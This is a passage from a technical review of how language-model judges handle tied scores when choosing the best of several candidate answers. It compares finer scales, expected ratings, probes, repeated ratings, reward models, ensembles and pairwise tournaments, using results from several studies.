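Random guessing would score about 50% and would almost never score zero on 140 pairs, so these two judges must have either tied almost every pair or consistently preferred the damaged copy. Ties are more likely, because the judge gave four whole-number marks from 1 to 5, and their average can take only 17 values. Some planted errors were also tiny compared with the text around them, such as two swapped citation numbers in a report or "admits" changed to "admit". When the judges scored only the step or passage that differed,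 Qwen3-32B rose from 0.0% to 21.4% on errors in the agents' reasoning and GPT-5.4 from 37.1% to 55.7%.

The study doesn't report tie rates. If each tie counted as half a point, a score of 0.0% could rise to as much as 50%, and 45.7% to as much as 72.9%. The strict results are good evidence that judges miss small errors in long documents, but they don't show that using these judges to pick an answer is worse than picking at random. Accuracy was even lower in the study's best-of-N test, which compares the original with four to seven damaged copies.

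Sometimes a tie is the right verdict. Malik and colleagues include 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and give models credit for scoring the correct answers close together. *Ties Matter* (2023), a paper on automatic measures of translation quality, counts a tie as correct if the human scores also tie. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tests pairwise judges on answers that differ only in citation-like decoration, which should tie, and on answers of moderately different quality, where a tie means that the judge has lost information. These rules suit a test of grading. A test of selection that measures recovery needs no special rule for ties, because harmless ties don't lower recovery.

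### Gains that continue up to 40 candidates

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) found steady improvement as judges chose from more candidates, although a lenient judge should soon stop benefiting from them. Two small generators, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote up to 40 answers to each of 200 medical and 200 scientific questions. Two judges, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, scored each answer on its own from 0 to 100. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the selected answer.

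The selected answers scored higher than a single answer in all 32 combinations of generator, judge, subject and number of candidates. The average gain was 7.8 points with four candidates and 17.2 with 40. The mean quality of the candidates stayed about the same, so the improvement came from selection.

The tie-breaking rule did not inflate this result. When several answers shared the top score, the software took the one generated first. All the answers came from the same model with the same settings, so their order was unrelated to quality, and taking the first was like picking one at random.

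However, the judges had an unusual amount of help. Each question came with its own list of weighted criteria, and the judge had the same list that the grader later used. The prompt also defined scores of 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 and included an instruction to use the whole range. A judge that has to work out what a good answer to a customer's question contains would probably gain less. The generators were also weak, averaging between 26 and 55 out of 100 for a single answer, which left plenty of room for improvement.

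These conditions may also have delayed the point at which success levels off. With weak generators, detailed criteria and a 100-point scale, very high scores may be rare even among 40 answers. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the top scores tied in this experiment, so this is a guess.

A judge's gain can also grow without the judge choosing any better. The best of 40 answers is better than the best of four, so the oracle's gain grows too. If quality follows a bell curve, the expected maximum is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for four answers and 2.16 for 40, which is 2.1 times as far. The judges' average gain grew by a factor of 2.2, about what a judge with constant recovery would achieve, and there is no sign that ties limited the gain by the fortieth candidate. The study shows the oracle's scores only in a plot, so the actual recovery could be high or low.

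## Getting finer scores from one answer at a time

If a judge fails such a test because of ties, it may still be able to tell the answers apart, and a finer score may reveal this. Several methods produce finer scores while still showing the judge one answer at a time. A random draw picks the better of two tied answers half the time, so a finer score helps only if it does so more often.

### A wider scale

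The simplest change is to ask for a score from 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 5, which takes no extra judge calls. Girrbach and colleagues used both scales with their 12 judges and checked the scores against GPT-4's preferences between pairs of answers. They report how often the preferred answer scored strictly higher, and how often it scored higher or tied. The difference between these two figures is the share of ties, and subtracting the second from 100% gives the share of pairs the judge got wrong.

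On the five-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs, tied the two answers in 42.5%, and scored the preferred answer lower in 7.4%. On the ten-point scale, it got 61.2% right, tied 27.1%, and got 11.7% wrong. Ties fell by 15.4 percentage points, while right verdicts rose by 11.1 and wrong ones by 4.3, so the finer scale resolved about 72% of the broken ties correctly. The table gives the same calculation for all 12 judges.

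| Judge | Tied, 1–5 | Tied, 1–10 | Increase in right verdicts | Increase in wrong verdicts | Broken correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5% | 27.1% | 11.1 | 4.3 | 72% |
| Selene-1 70B | 43.8% | 34.0% | 6.4 | 3.4 | 65% |
| GLM-4 32B | 51.5% | 43.6% | 4.8 | 3.1 | 61% |
| Phi-4 14B | 62.2% | 39.7% | 13.3 | 9.2 | 59% |
| Qwen3 14B | 47.1% | 30.9% | 9.0 | 7.2 | 56% |
| Qwen3 32B | 51.4% | 27.9% | 12.7 | 10.8 | 54% |
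| Llama 3 8B | 42.8% | 22.9% | 10.1 | 9.8 | 51% |
| Selene-1 8B | 58.9% | 45.0% | 6.9 | 7.0 | 50% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 69.0% | 33.8% | 17.4 | 17.8 | 49% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 60.3% | 30.7% | 14.0 | 15.6 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 51.8% | 44.2% | 3.2 | 4.4 | 42% |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | 57.1% | 47.7% | 3.8 | 5.6 | 40% |
| Average | 53.2% | 35.6% | 9.4 | 8.2 | 53% |

These are net changes, because a judge can also change its verdict on a pair that it hadn't tied. InternLM2.5 20B had the largest drop in ties, but its accuracy didn't improve. If each tie counts as half right, its accuracy was 51.4% on the short scale and 51.2% on the long one. The average over all 12 judges rose only from 60.4% to 61.0%. On a broader collection of ten sets of answer pairs, the gain was somewhat larger, between one and three percentage points for each of seven judges.

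Noise explains part of the pattern. When Prometheus 2 7B and Llama 3 8B rated the same answer repeatedly, they gave their most common score only 40–50% of the time. Random variation too small to change a score on a short scale can separate two answers on a longer one, and it favours the worse answer as often as the better one. The wording of the prompt may also have contributed. The ten-point prompt printed in the paper describes ten scores but asks for a whole number between 1 and 5. Many averages were above 7, so the judges evidently used the upper half of the scale, but the contradiction could have affected some of their scores.

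Offering a model far more than ten scores doesn't reliably reduce ties. Wang and colleagues compared scales of 1 to 9 and 1 to 99. With the wider scale, ties rose from 17% to 20% of pairs for GPT-4o and fell from 35% to 24% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench fell by 2.3 points, and Llama's hardly changed. A model asked for a number up to 99 tends to mostly give a few round ones. GPT-5 did this when Landesberg offered it 101 scores, using only about 20 of them.

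In Landesberg's calculation for a judge with a fixed amount of noise, going from five levels to ten raises recovery by about ten percentage points, but going from 20 to 100 adds only about two. These gains are upper estimates because the calculation assumes the judge uses the levels evenly.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The models' average scores agreed best with the students' on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. This doesn't necessarily count against a wider scale, because the raters could give fractions such as 4.3, so even the 0–5 scale had far more than six possible scores. The study also measured absolute agreement, which falls if a judge adds a point to every answer's score, even though the ranking stays the same.

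Li and colleagues compared each model's scores across the three scales. After rescaling, the scores matched well on tasks with fairly clear criteria, such as rating how similar two sentences are, but much less well on open-ended chat answers and summaries, so changing the scale can change more than the units. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tried five scales from 1–3 to 1–100 on 30 combinations of judge and dataset, and each scale was the best for at least one combination. Developers therefore have to test the scale's width with the judge and prompts they will use.

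### The expected rating

The expected rating uses the judge's probabilities for all the possible scores, instead of only the most probable score:

> expected rating = Σ s × p(s)

The sum runs over every score s on the scale, and p(s) is the judge's probability for that score. Suppose a judge rates two answers as follows:

| Answer | Probability of 5 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 3 | Most probable score | Expected rating |
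| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 5 | 4.8 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 5 | 4.4 |

Both answers get a 5 if the software takes the most probable score, but A has the higher expected rating. Getting this finer score requires no extra work from the judge model, as long as the software can read the probabilities.

Wang and colleagues compared the expected rating with the most probable score on two collections of answer pairs, using both single ratings and pairwise comparisons. The expected rating was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The table shows the results for single ratings from 1 to 9 on RewardBench, where each tie counts as half right. In the columns headed "reasoning", the judge wrote a short explanation before its score.

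| Judge | Most probable, reasoning | Expected, reasoning | Most probable, no reasoning | Expected, no reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Almost all of the gain without reasoning came from ties that the expected rating broke correctly. GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the expected rating was higher for the right answer 72% of the time. Breaking ties on 17% of pairs with 72% accuracy instead of 50% adds 3.7 points, and the full gain was 4.0. For Llama 3.1 8B, 35% of pairs tied and the expected rating was right on 69% of them, which adds 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained. These ties hid information about quality, but the ties that a wider scale broke in the Girrbach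 study often did not.

Reasoning before the score removes much of this information. Once a judge has written that an answer is accurate but brief, for example, it puts nearly all the probability on one score. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation of the score probabilities averaged 10.3% of the width of the scale without reasoning and 3.9% with it. Across the four judges, dropping the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for the expected rating and 1.4 points for the most probable score. Landesberg also found no benefit from reasoning on a sample of 300 prompts, where accuracy was 39% when the judge gave only a score and 35% when it reasoned step by step first.

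These judges wrote only brief explanations, and none was trained to reason at length, as the strongest current models are. On a hard mathematics problem, a judge may need to work through the solution to notice an error. In that case, the developer can keep the reasoning and average the scores from several runs, since different lines of reasoning can lead to different scores.

Some users need a whole number, such as for a dashboard. Wang and colleagues found that rounding the expected rating on a scale of 1 to 99 worked nearly as well as not rounding. With rounding, GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in only 3% of pairs and was 86.5% accurate, compared with 81.7% when they used its most probable score on the same scale.

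They also tried subtracting a penalty for the risk that an answer is worse than its average rating suggests. The penalty is the square root of the average squared shortfall below the expected rating, where ratings above the expected one count as zero shortfall. In the example, this lowers A from 4.8 to 4.4 and B from 4.4 to 3.8. B drops more because it has some chance of being a 3. For single ratings without reasoning on RewardBench, the penalty raised accuracy by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama, which is too little to matter much.

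### Longer lists, and probabilities that can't be trusted

Girrbach and colleagues ran a test that was closer to best-of-N selection than these tests on pairs. They had 22 models each answer 1,000 prompts. GPT-5-Mini ranked the 22 answers to each prompt, and the researchers computed the rank correlation between that ranking and each judge's scores.

| Judge | Ratings from 1 to 10 | Expected rating | Probability of "yes" | Trained probe |
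| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.35 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.31 | Not tested |
| Phi-4 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.25 | No usable scores | −0.05 | 0.36 |

The expected rating helped the first three judges, and Llama's correlation rose by half. But the correlation covers the whole order of 22 answers, so it doesn't measure how often the judge put the best one first. The reference is also another language model's judgment, and the 22 answers differ more in style than answers from one generator would.

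With Qwen3 14B, the expected rating tended to rank worse answers above better ones. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities. Another possible cause is that Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so a 10 begins with the token "1", while Llama 3 and Phi-4 have one token for the whole number. The researchers used a scale up to 10 and read only the next token. If a judge puts a probability of 0.7 on a 10 and 0.3 on a 9, the expected rating should be 9.7. Software that reads the first digit of the 10 as a 1 gets 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.4, and ranks the answer below one that is sure to get a 4.

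A scale of 1 to 9 avoids this problem because every score is a single digit. Checking how much of the total probability falls on valid scores also helps. If a judge is about to write "The" or "Score:", it gives the digits very little probability, and how that small share is divided among them may be meaningless. Prometheus had this kind of trouble because it didn't follow Girrbach's prompts. The expected rating worked well with the same model in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so the failure came from how Girrbach's prompts asked for the score.

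Some commercial services don't return token probabilities. The developer can instead have the judge rate each answer several times with random sampling and average the ratings. This average approaches the expected rating as the number of ratings grows. Services that return probabilities for only the few most probable tokens are usually good enough for a nine-point scale, since those tokens have nearly all the probability.

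### The probability of "yes"

A judge can also answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a reply is good, and the probability of "yes" is the score. This avoids the problem with two-digit numbers and, like the expected rating, takes one call and one token per answer.

Compared with ten-point ratings with ties broken at random, this method raised average accuracy over the ten sets of answer pairs from 75% to 80% for Qwen3 32B and from 76% to 80% for Qwen2.5 72B. It lowered average accuracy from 78% to 74% for Selene-1 70B and from 76% to 75% for Llama 3.3 70B.

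The results depended strongly on the kind of answers. On RewardBench 2, where most prompts have one right answer and several wrong ones, Phi-4 rose from 73% to 86%. On a set of questions that call for long explanations, it fell from 76% to 59%, and Selene-1 fell from 74% to 47%, slightly worse than chance. A likely reason is that a yes-or-no question separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones but does little to separate two acceptable ones. If both get a "yes" with a probability near 1, the remaining difference in probability may be unrelated to quality.

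Most of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1. That doesn't affect the order, because 0.998 is still higher than 0.996, but rounding to two decimal places turns both into 1.00 and creates a tie. Storing the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "yes" and "no" avoids these ties.

### Probes on the judge's activations

A language model represents the text it has read as long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its token probabilities from them. A probe is a small model that reads a score directly from the activations. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

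> score = w · z + b

Here z is the list of the judge's activations just before it gives its verdict. Training sets the weights w and the constant b but doesn't change the judge. A reward model has the same kind of output layer, but its makers usually train the rest of the network too.

Girrbach and colleagues trained probes on answers labelled good or bad. One version used answers from the Tülu collection that GPT-4 had preferred or rejected. The other counted every answer from a strong model as good and every answer from a weak one as bad, so the answers didn't need marking.

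Averaged over the ten sets of pairs, probes on Phi-4 were about 80% accurate, the same as its expected ratings. Probes helped more with judges whose probabilities had given poor results. They reached 78% on Qwen3 14B, against 64% for its expected ratings, and 73% on Prometheus, against 66% for its ratings from 1 to 10. These two models' activations therefore contained information about quality that was missing from their scores.

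The choice of training labels clearly affected how well the probes ranked 22 answers. The probes in the table above were trained on Tülu preferences, and some of their advantage may come from the test prompts being from the same collection. When the labels reflected only whether a strong or weak model wrote each answer, the correlation was 0.37 for Qwen3 14B and 0.33 for Phi-4, lower than with the same judges' ordinary ten-point ratings. A probe trained this way may partly learn to recognise which model wrote an answer, which doesn't help when one model wrote all the candidates.

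A probe also needs more preparation than the other methods. The developer needs access to the judge's activations, which rules out most commercial services, and must retrain the probe whenever the judge model changes. Girrbach and colleagues saw considerable variation between training runs, so each new probe needs its own selection test.

### Averaging repeated ratings

If the software samples the score from the judge's probabilities, two ratings of the same answer can differ. The mean of K ratings is less noisy than one rating and can take more values. For example, the mean of five ratings from 1 to 5 can take 21 values. Averaging helps only with random sampling, because a judge that always gives its most probable score would return the same number every time.

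Suppose a judge's expected ratings for two answers are 4.4 and 4.2, and single ratings of either answer have a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard deviation of the difference between the two means is

> 0.6 × √(2/K)

If the mean ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the first answer comes out ahead 59% of the time with one rating each, 70% with five and 85% with 20. With many more ratings, it would almost always come out ahead, even if the second answer is actually better, because averaging removes noise from the judge's ratings but doesn't correct a mistaken preference.

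Landesberg tested this on 500 prompts with four answers each. Using the mean of five ratings instead of a single one cut the share of prompts with a top tie from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose much less, from 48.4% to 51.4%, or about 15 more prompts out of 500. (The starting figure is well above the 31.6% top-1 accuracy in Landesberg's main test, so the two may not have the same definition.)

Almost every prompt started with a tie, so nearly all of the three-point gain must come from the 70% of prompts where averaging broke the tie. On those prompts, the choice became about four points more accurate. Most of the broken ties therefore added little accuracy, and with only 500 prompts, even this small gain is uncertain.

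Five ratings of four answers take 20 judge calls instead of four. Landesberg also simulated a cheaper version on the same data:

1. Rate every answer once.
2. If the best score leads the second best by at least 10 points out of 100, stop.
3. Otherwise, rate only the top two answers again, until one leads by that much or each has had three ratings.

This version reached 51.0% with an average of 7.7 calls per prompt, so it kept 87% of the gain with less than a quarter of the extra calls. It can use at most eight calls, so it hardly ever stopped early. It used fewer calls because it rated only two answers again instead of four, and gave each of them three ratings in total instead of five. The drawback is that when three or four answers tie for the top score, it has to leave some of them out before it has any reason to prefer the others.

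When a judge scores without reasoning, a single call is enough to compute the expected rating, which is the value that the average of repeated ratings would approach. Repeated ratings are mainly useful when the rating probabilities are unavailable or the judge reasons before scoring.

### Reward models

Reward models, which almost never tie, also score one answer at a time. Zhou and colleagues included three of them in JETTS, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 27 billion. The best of the three had an average normalized helpfulness of 0.113, compared with 0.050 for the best judge using single ratings, SFR-Judge 70B with the plain prompt.

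A reward model with at most 27 billion parameters therefore chose better answers than a judge with 70 billion, using the same ten calls per prompt. Each call also takes less compute, since a reward model doesn't write feedback. Only two of the judges that compared answers in pairs did better, at 0.171 and 0.177. Both had 70 billion parameters and needed at least 45 comparisons per prompt.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from having no ties, because the reward models, unlike the judges that gave single ratings, were trained directly to score better answers above worse ones. A fairer test would round the reward models' scores to five levels and measure how much their helpfulness fell.

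Reward models share some of the judges' weaknesses. Their picks helped most on general instructions, less on mathematics, and were mostly worse than the greedy answer on programming, the same order as for most judges. Reward models are also harder to adapt than judges. A developer can tell a judge that replies must mention the refund policy, but a reward model generally applies the standard of quality it learned in training.

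### Combining several judges

Different judges may make different mistakes, so combining their scores can break ties and cancel some errors. JudgeMoE combines the full score probabilities of six small judges with 7 to 12 billion parameters, instead of reducing each judge to one number first. For every answer, a small neural network gives each judge j a weight α_j, and the weights add up to 1. The combined probability of a score k is

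> q(k) ∝ exp[(1/T) Σ α_j log p_j(k)]

Here p_j(k) is judge j's probability for score k, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Liu and colleagues set the constant T to 0.7; values below 1 sharpen the result. The final score is the expected rating under the combined probabilities.

With equal weights and T = 1, the formula takes the geometric mean of the judges' probabilities. This favors ratings the judges agree on, but it also gives an overconfident judge a lot of influence. Suppose two judges put 0.9 on a 5 and 0.1 on a 4, while a third puts 0.001 on a 5 and 0.999 on a 4. Ordinary averaging gives the 5 a probability of 0.60 and an expected rating of 4.6. The geometric mean gives the 5 a probability of only 0.30 and an expected rating of 4.3, so the combined result favors the 4 even though two of the three judges strongly preferred the 5. The learned weights are meant to limit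 such a judge's influence.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on five datasets with two scales each. Its average rank correlation with human scores was 0.383, compared with 0.304 when all six judges had equal weights and 0.341 for the best single judge on each test. The gain over the best single judge was too small to be conclusive. After they added six more tests, the average gain over the best single judge was 0.039, and the method did better in 12 of the 16 tests. They couldn't show a clear gain over a simpler method that gives each judge a fixed weight based on its past errors.

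The judges' errors were too similar for a large improvement. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.78. If m judges have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error, as a share of one judge's, is

> ρ + (1 − ρ)/m

For six judges this is 0.81, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not bring it below 0.78. Six judges use six times as many calls as one judge to remove about a fifth of the error variance.

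Adding members to a pool can also make the combined score worse. On one translation test, a weak judge pulled the correlation down to 0.04, and it rose to 0.16 when the researchers kept only the two best judges and retrained the weights. On another, COMET, a specialised measure of translation quality, had a correlation of 0.43 by itself, but adding it to a pool of three judges lowered the pool's correlation from 0.25 to 0.16.

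These tests all measured how well scores matched human scores over a whole dataset, and none measured best-of-N selection. The method also needs human scores to train its weights. A developer who has human scores for several answers per prompt could first use them to check whether picking answers by the best single judge's expected rating already works well enough.

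## Choosing among answers that remain tied

A finer score removes many ties, but some usually remain. The judge can then compare the tied answers with one another, which takes more calls, or the software can apply a rule that needs no judge.

### Comparing every pair in both orders

In their round robin, Zhou and colleagues had the judge compare each of the 45 pairs in both orders. An answer earned one point if it won in both orders, and each answer earned half a point if the verdict flipped. If several answers tied for the highest total, a random draw decided the winner.

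The half points stop position bias from producing a false winner. A judge that always preferred the answer shown first would give all ten answers 4.5 points, and a random draw would pick the winner. A judge with real preferences can also produce a tie. If A and C both beat B in both orders, but the verdict between A and C changes with the order, then A and C each get 1.5 points from these comparisons. Ties for first place are still much rarer than with single ratings, because ten answers can spread over 19 possible totals from 0 to 9.

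With this procedure, SFR-Judge 70B picked a correct answer from DeepSeek-Math 7B's ten on 29.68% of the MATH problems, compared with 24.87% for single ratings under the plain prompt. That is about 393 correct picks instead of 329, out of the 625 problems that had a correct answer among the ten. Normalized helpfulness rose from 0.22 to 0.39. The procedure required 90 judge calls per problem instead of ten.

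Not every judge gained. The table averages results over all 44 combinations of generator and dataset. The published averages for the two Prometheus judges come from single ratings, their best method, so the table gives only an upper limit for comparison.

| Judge | Best average with single ratings | Average with pairwise comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.050 | 0.171 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | −0.022 | 0.013 |
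| SFR-Judge 8B | −0.037 | 0.035 |
| Prometheus 8x7B | −0.079 | No higher than −0.079 |
| Prometheus 7B | −0.107 | No higher than −0.107 |

Averaged over judges, pairwise comparison did better than single ratings on every dataset except MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks. Pairwise comparison also beat the greedy answer on GSM8k, MATH and AlpacaEval, but not on CHAMP, which, like MATH, is a set of competition problems. No method beat the greedy answer on MBPP+ or on IFEval, the set of requests with checkable conditions.

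On programming tasks, pairwise comparison can do worse than picking at random. DeepSeek-Coder's greedy answers to the MBPP+ tasks pass 66.14% of the time, and a random pick passes 62.12%. SFR-Judge 70B's pairwise picks pass 60.58% of the time, and Prometheus 7B's only 53.44%. With single ratings, Prometheus 7B's picks pass 62.26% of the time, close to the random rate, because ties limit how much its preferences affect the choice. Pairwise comparison gives those preferences more effect.

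A judge's size relative to the generator also mattered in mathematics. Choosing answers with a judge about a tenth of the generator's size, such as an 8-billion-parameter judge for a 70-billion-parameter generator, did worse on average than using the greedy answer. The researchers also rewrote SFR-Judge 8B's pairwise instructions separately for mathematics and programming, putting correctness first. Its results fell slightly on every dataset, but no single drop was statistically significant.

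### Two tests that disagree

Landesberg ran two tests of pairwise comparison with opposite results. In the larger one, GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers, first by rating each answer separately from 0 to 100 and then by comparing the two side by side. The pairwise prompt allowed a tie only if the answers were "truly indistinguishable". Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% of pairs, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%.

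The second test was closer to best-of-N selection. The judge compared all six pairs among four candidates, and the candidate with the best record won.

| Test | Size | Recovery, single ratings | Recovery, comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs, GPT-5 | 7,000 pairs | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Four candidates, GPT-4.1-mini | 100 prompts | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Four candidates, GPT-5 | 40 prompts | 79.8% | 68.6% |

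Comparison did worse with both judges, although it used 2.4 times as many tokens as single ratings with GPT-4.1-mini and 2.1 times as many with GPT-5.

The first test looks solid. Its 500 easy pairs, in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful, can't explain the gain. The two recovery figures match a calculation that counts every pair equally, whatever the difference between the labels. If both methods got all the easy pairs right, recovery on the other 6,500 would still be about 15% for single ratings and 58% for comparison. The most useful result for breaking ties comes from the 3,662 pairs that GPT-5 had rated equal although their labels differed. Comparison picked the better answer in 78.5% of them, while a random draw would get 50%. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the labels were close to 94.1% when they were far apart.

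The second test is small. Judging by the main benchmark, its margin of error would be about ±13 percentage points with 100 prompts and ±21 with 40. The 11-point difference for GPT-5 could easily be due to chance, and the 14-point difference for GPT-4.1-mini might be too.

However, chance can't explain GPT-5's 79.8% with single ratings, because the same model recovered only 21.0% on the main benchmark. The candidates or the labels probably differed from the benchmark's. The candidates may have been easier, which can raise recovery a great deal, or the labels may have come from GPT-5.2, as they did in two of Landesberg's other small tests. The description of this test leaves both possibilities open.

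A rough calculation shows where the two tests conflict. Suppose the quality of four answers follows a bell curve, and each of the six comparisons favours the better answer with probability p, independently of the others. Working through all 64 possible sets of results gives the expected recovery:

| Comparisons that favour the better answer | Expected recovery |
| --- | --- |
| 56% | About 12% |
| 80% | 63% |
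| 83% | 69% |

GPT-5 was right on about 81% of the 7,000 pairs, counting ties as half right. That accuracy should give a recovery of about 65% among four candidates, and the recovery in the test was 68.6%. GPT-5's comparisons therefore seem to have been about as good in both tests, and the conflict comes from its single ratings, which did badly in one test and very well in the other. When single ratings already recover 80% of the possible gain, ties do little harm, and comparison mostly adds new errors.

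GPT-4.1-mini's 12.3%, by contrast, corresponds to comparisons barely better than a coin toss. The judge saw each pair in only one order, so position bias may have determined many of the results.

A third result from Landesberg supports comparison. On 3,741 prompts with four candidates each, counting wins in the available comparisons recovered 51.3% of the possible gain, compared with 20.7% for single ratings. Hardly any of these prompts had results for all six pairs, but even a few comparisons can help a great deal. If quality follows a bell curve, a single correct comparison between two of the four answers would recover about 55% of the possible gain.

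### Tournaments with fewer comparisons

A tournament can pick a winner without comparing every pair. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models judge their own solutions to programming and mathematics problems. Their method borrows the Swiss system from chess, in which players with similar scores meet. It starts with random pairs and gives every solution a minimum number of comparisons. It then ranks the solutions by their results so far and pairs neighbours that have not yet been compared.

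In each comparison, the model rates both solutions from 1 to 10, and a clear win counts for more than a narrow one. The weight of a comparison is the difference between the two ratings divided by 9, with a small minimum so that a near-draw still counts. For example, a solution that wins 9 to 3 and then loses 6 to 7 has a weighted win rate of

> (6/9) / (6/9 + 1/9) ≈ 0.86

With 16 solutions, the researchers used 16, 32 or 48 comparisons, while a full round robin would need 120.

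Single ratings on the same ten-point scale did worse than the tournament. On CodeContests, a set of 165 programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy was 66.06% with single ratings and 73.33% with the tournament. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 reported bugs in real software, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among eight of its own fixes. It resolved 33.3% of the bugs with comparison, 28.3% with single ratings, and 26.3% when the first fix was simply taken. Comparison kept its advantage when Singh and colleagues also counted the calls used to write solutions. With 64 calls in all, a small Qwen model averaged about 45% on the programming sets with comparison and 33% with single ratings.

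Choosing close opponents seemed to help, though the evidence is limited. On 131 programming problems, accuracy was 76.3% with Swiss pairing and 72.5% with random pairing, a difference of five problems.

Two of their examples show different ways single ratings can fail. In one, only four of 16 solutions were correct, but 12 got the top score of 10. The single ratings led to a solution that was too slow for large inputs, while comparing the solutions led to a faster, correct one. In the other, the only correct solution got an 8 and a wrong one got a 10. Comparing only the solutions tied at the top would not have corrected this ranking error.

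A knockout needs even fewer matches, because each match eliminates one answer. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, ran knockouts among eight answers, which takes seven matches. They judged each match with five separate prompts, each covering one aspect, such as logical soundness. They ran each prompt with the pair in both orders, and if the verdict flipped, they chose that prompt's vote at random. The answer with more votes advanced.

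The researchers tested three generators on five tasks: two mathematics contests, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions and two chess tasks. The knockout had the best result in 14 of the 15 combinations. It beat majority voting in all but one, and it always beat a reward model and a method that judges one answer at a time, approving or rejecting it on each of the same five aspects. With GPT-5.2 as the generator, accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest was 82.67% for the knockout, 78.00% for the one-at-a-time method and 66.00% for majority voting.

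But when Guan and Du replaced the five aspects with five repetitions of a general question about which solution was better, the knockout did worse than the separate approvals in nine of ten combinations. Its accuracy on the same AIME problems fell to 69.33%. Asking about specific aspects therefore mattered at least as much as showing two answers together.

A knockout can also eliminate the best answer after one wrong judgment. Across tasks and generators, a majority vote across the five prompts picked the correct solution in 78.4% to 92.3% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one. If only one of eight answers is correct, it has to win three such matches in a row, and its chance of doing so is between 48% and 79% if errors are independent. The risk is smaller when several answers are correct. Changing the starting order made little difference in these experiments.

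The same method can settle ties by a secondary preference. Adding a prompt that favoured concise solutions, at three times the normal weight, shortened the selected AIME solutions by 13% to 16%. No weight tested reduced the number of correct answers by more than three on either mathematics contest. However, the knockout reads up to about four times as many tokens as the separate approvals, and its rounds must run one after another, which adds delay.

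### Rating everything first and comparing only the tied answers

A developer can combine the two methods by rating all ten answers once and comparing only those in the tied set. If k answers tie, comparing every pair of them in both orders takes k(k − 1) calls, so the total is

> 10 + k(k − 1)

If the judge sees each pair in both orders, a full round robin among all ten answers takes 90 calls without any rating. A knockout takes nine matches, or 18 calls.

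| Answers in the tied set | Rate all, then compare every tied pair | Rate all, then run a knockout among the tied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 16 | 14 |
| 5 | 30 | 18 |
| 9 | 82 | 26 |
| 10 | 100 | 28 |

With three tied answers, the combined method needs 16 calls instead of 90. The saving shrinks quickly as more answers tie. With ten tied answers, the method needs ten more calls than a full round robin because the ratings eliminated no answers. If the judge sees each pair in only one order, the method already needs more calls than the round robin at nine tied answers, 46 instead of 45. Compared with a knockout among all ten, rating first saves calls only when fewer than five answers tie.

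Comparison takes more computation than these counts suggest, because each pairwise prompt contains two answers. With three tied answers, the judge reads 22 answers in total, counting repeats, compared with 180 in a full round robin.

The average size of the tied set is a poor predictor of the number of calls needed. If every tied set had six answers, each prompt would take 40 calls. If half had two answers and half had ten, the average size would still be six, but the average number of calls per prompt would be 56. The most lenient judges in JETTS, which rated all ten answers equally high, would require the most calls when used this way.

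If several tied solutions to a mathematics problem give the same final answer, they are all correct or all incorrect, so the judge needs to see only one of them. A tied set of ten solutions with three different final answers then takes six pairwise calls instead of 90.

The combined method can't correct ranking errors, so it suits a judge whose losses come mainly from ties. The 78.5% accuracy on GPT-5's tied pairs is the best evidence that a second look can help, but none of these studies tested the combined method on larger tied sets.

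### Rules that need no more judge calls

If the greedy answer is in the tied set, the software can keep it. In the JETTS data, the greedy answer was better on average than a random pick in 37 of the 44 combinations of generator and dataset, worse in six and equal in one. If a judge ties every answer, keeping the greedy one instead of picking at random raises average normalized helpfulness from −0.193 to zero. The largest gain would be for the Qwen mathematics model on CHAMP, where greedy answers are right 62.96% of the time and random picks 46.26%.

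The rule's value for an ordinary judge is less certain, because it depends on how good the greedy answer is when tied with others. Zhou and colleagues did not test this. Two of the six exceptions were the Qwen models' answers to the general requests in AlpacaEval, so a developer working with open-ended requests should check the rule before relying on it.

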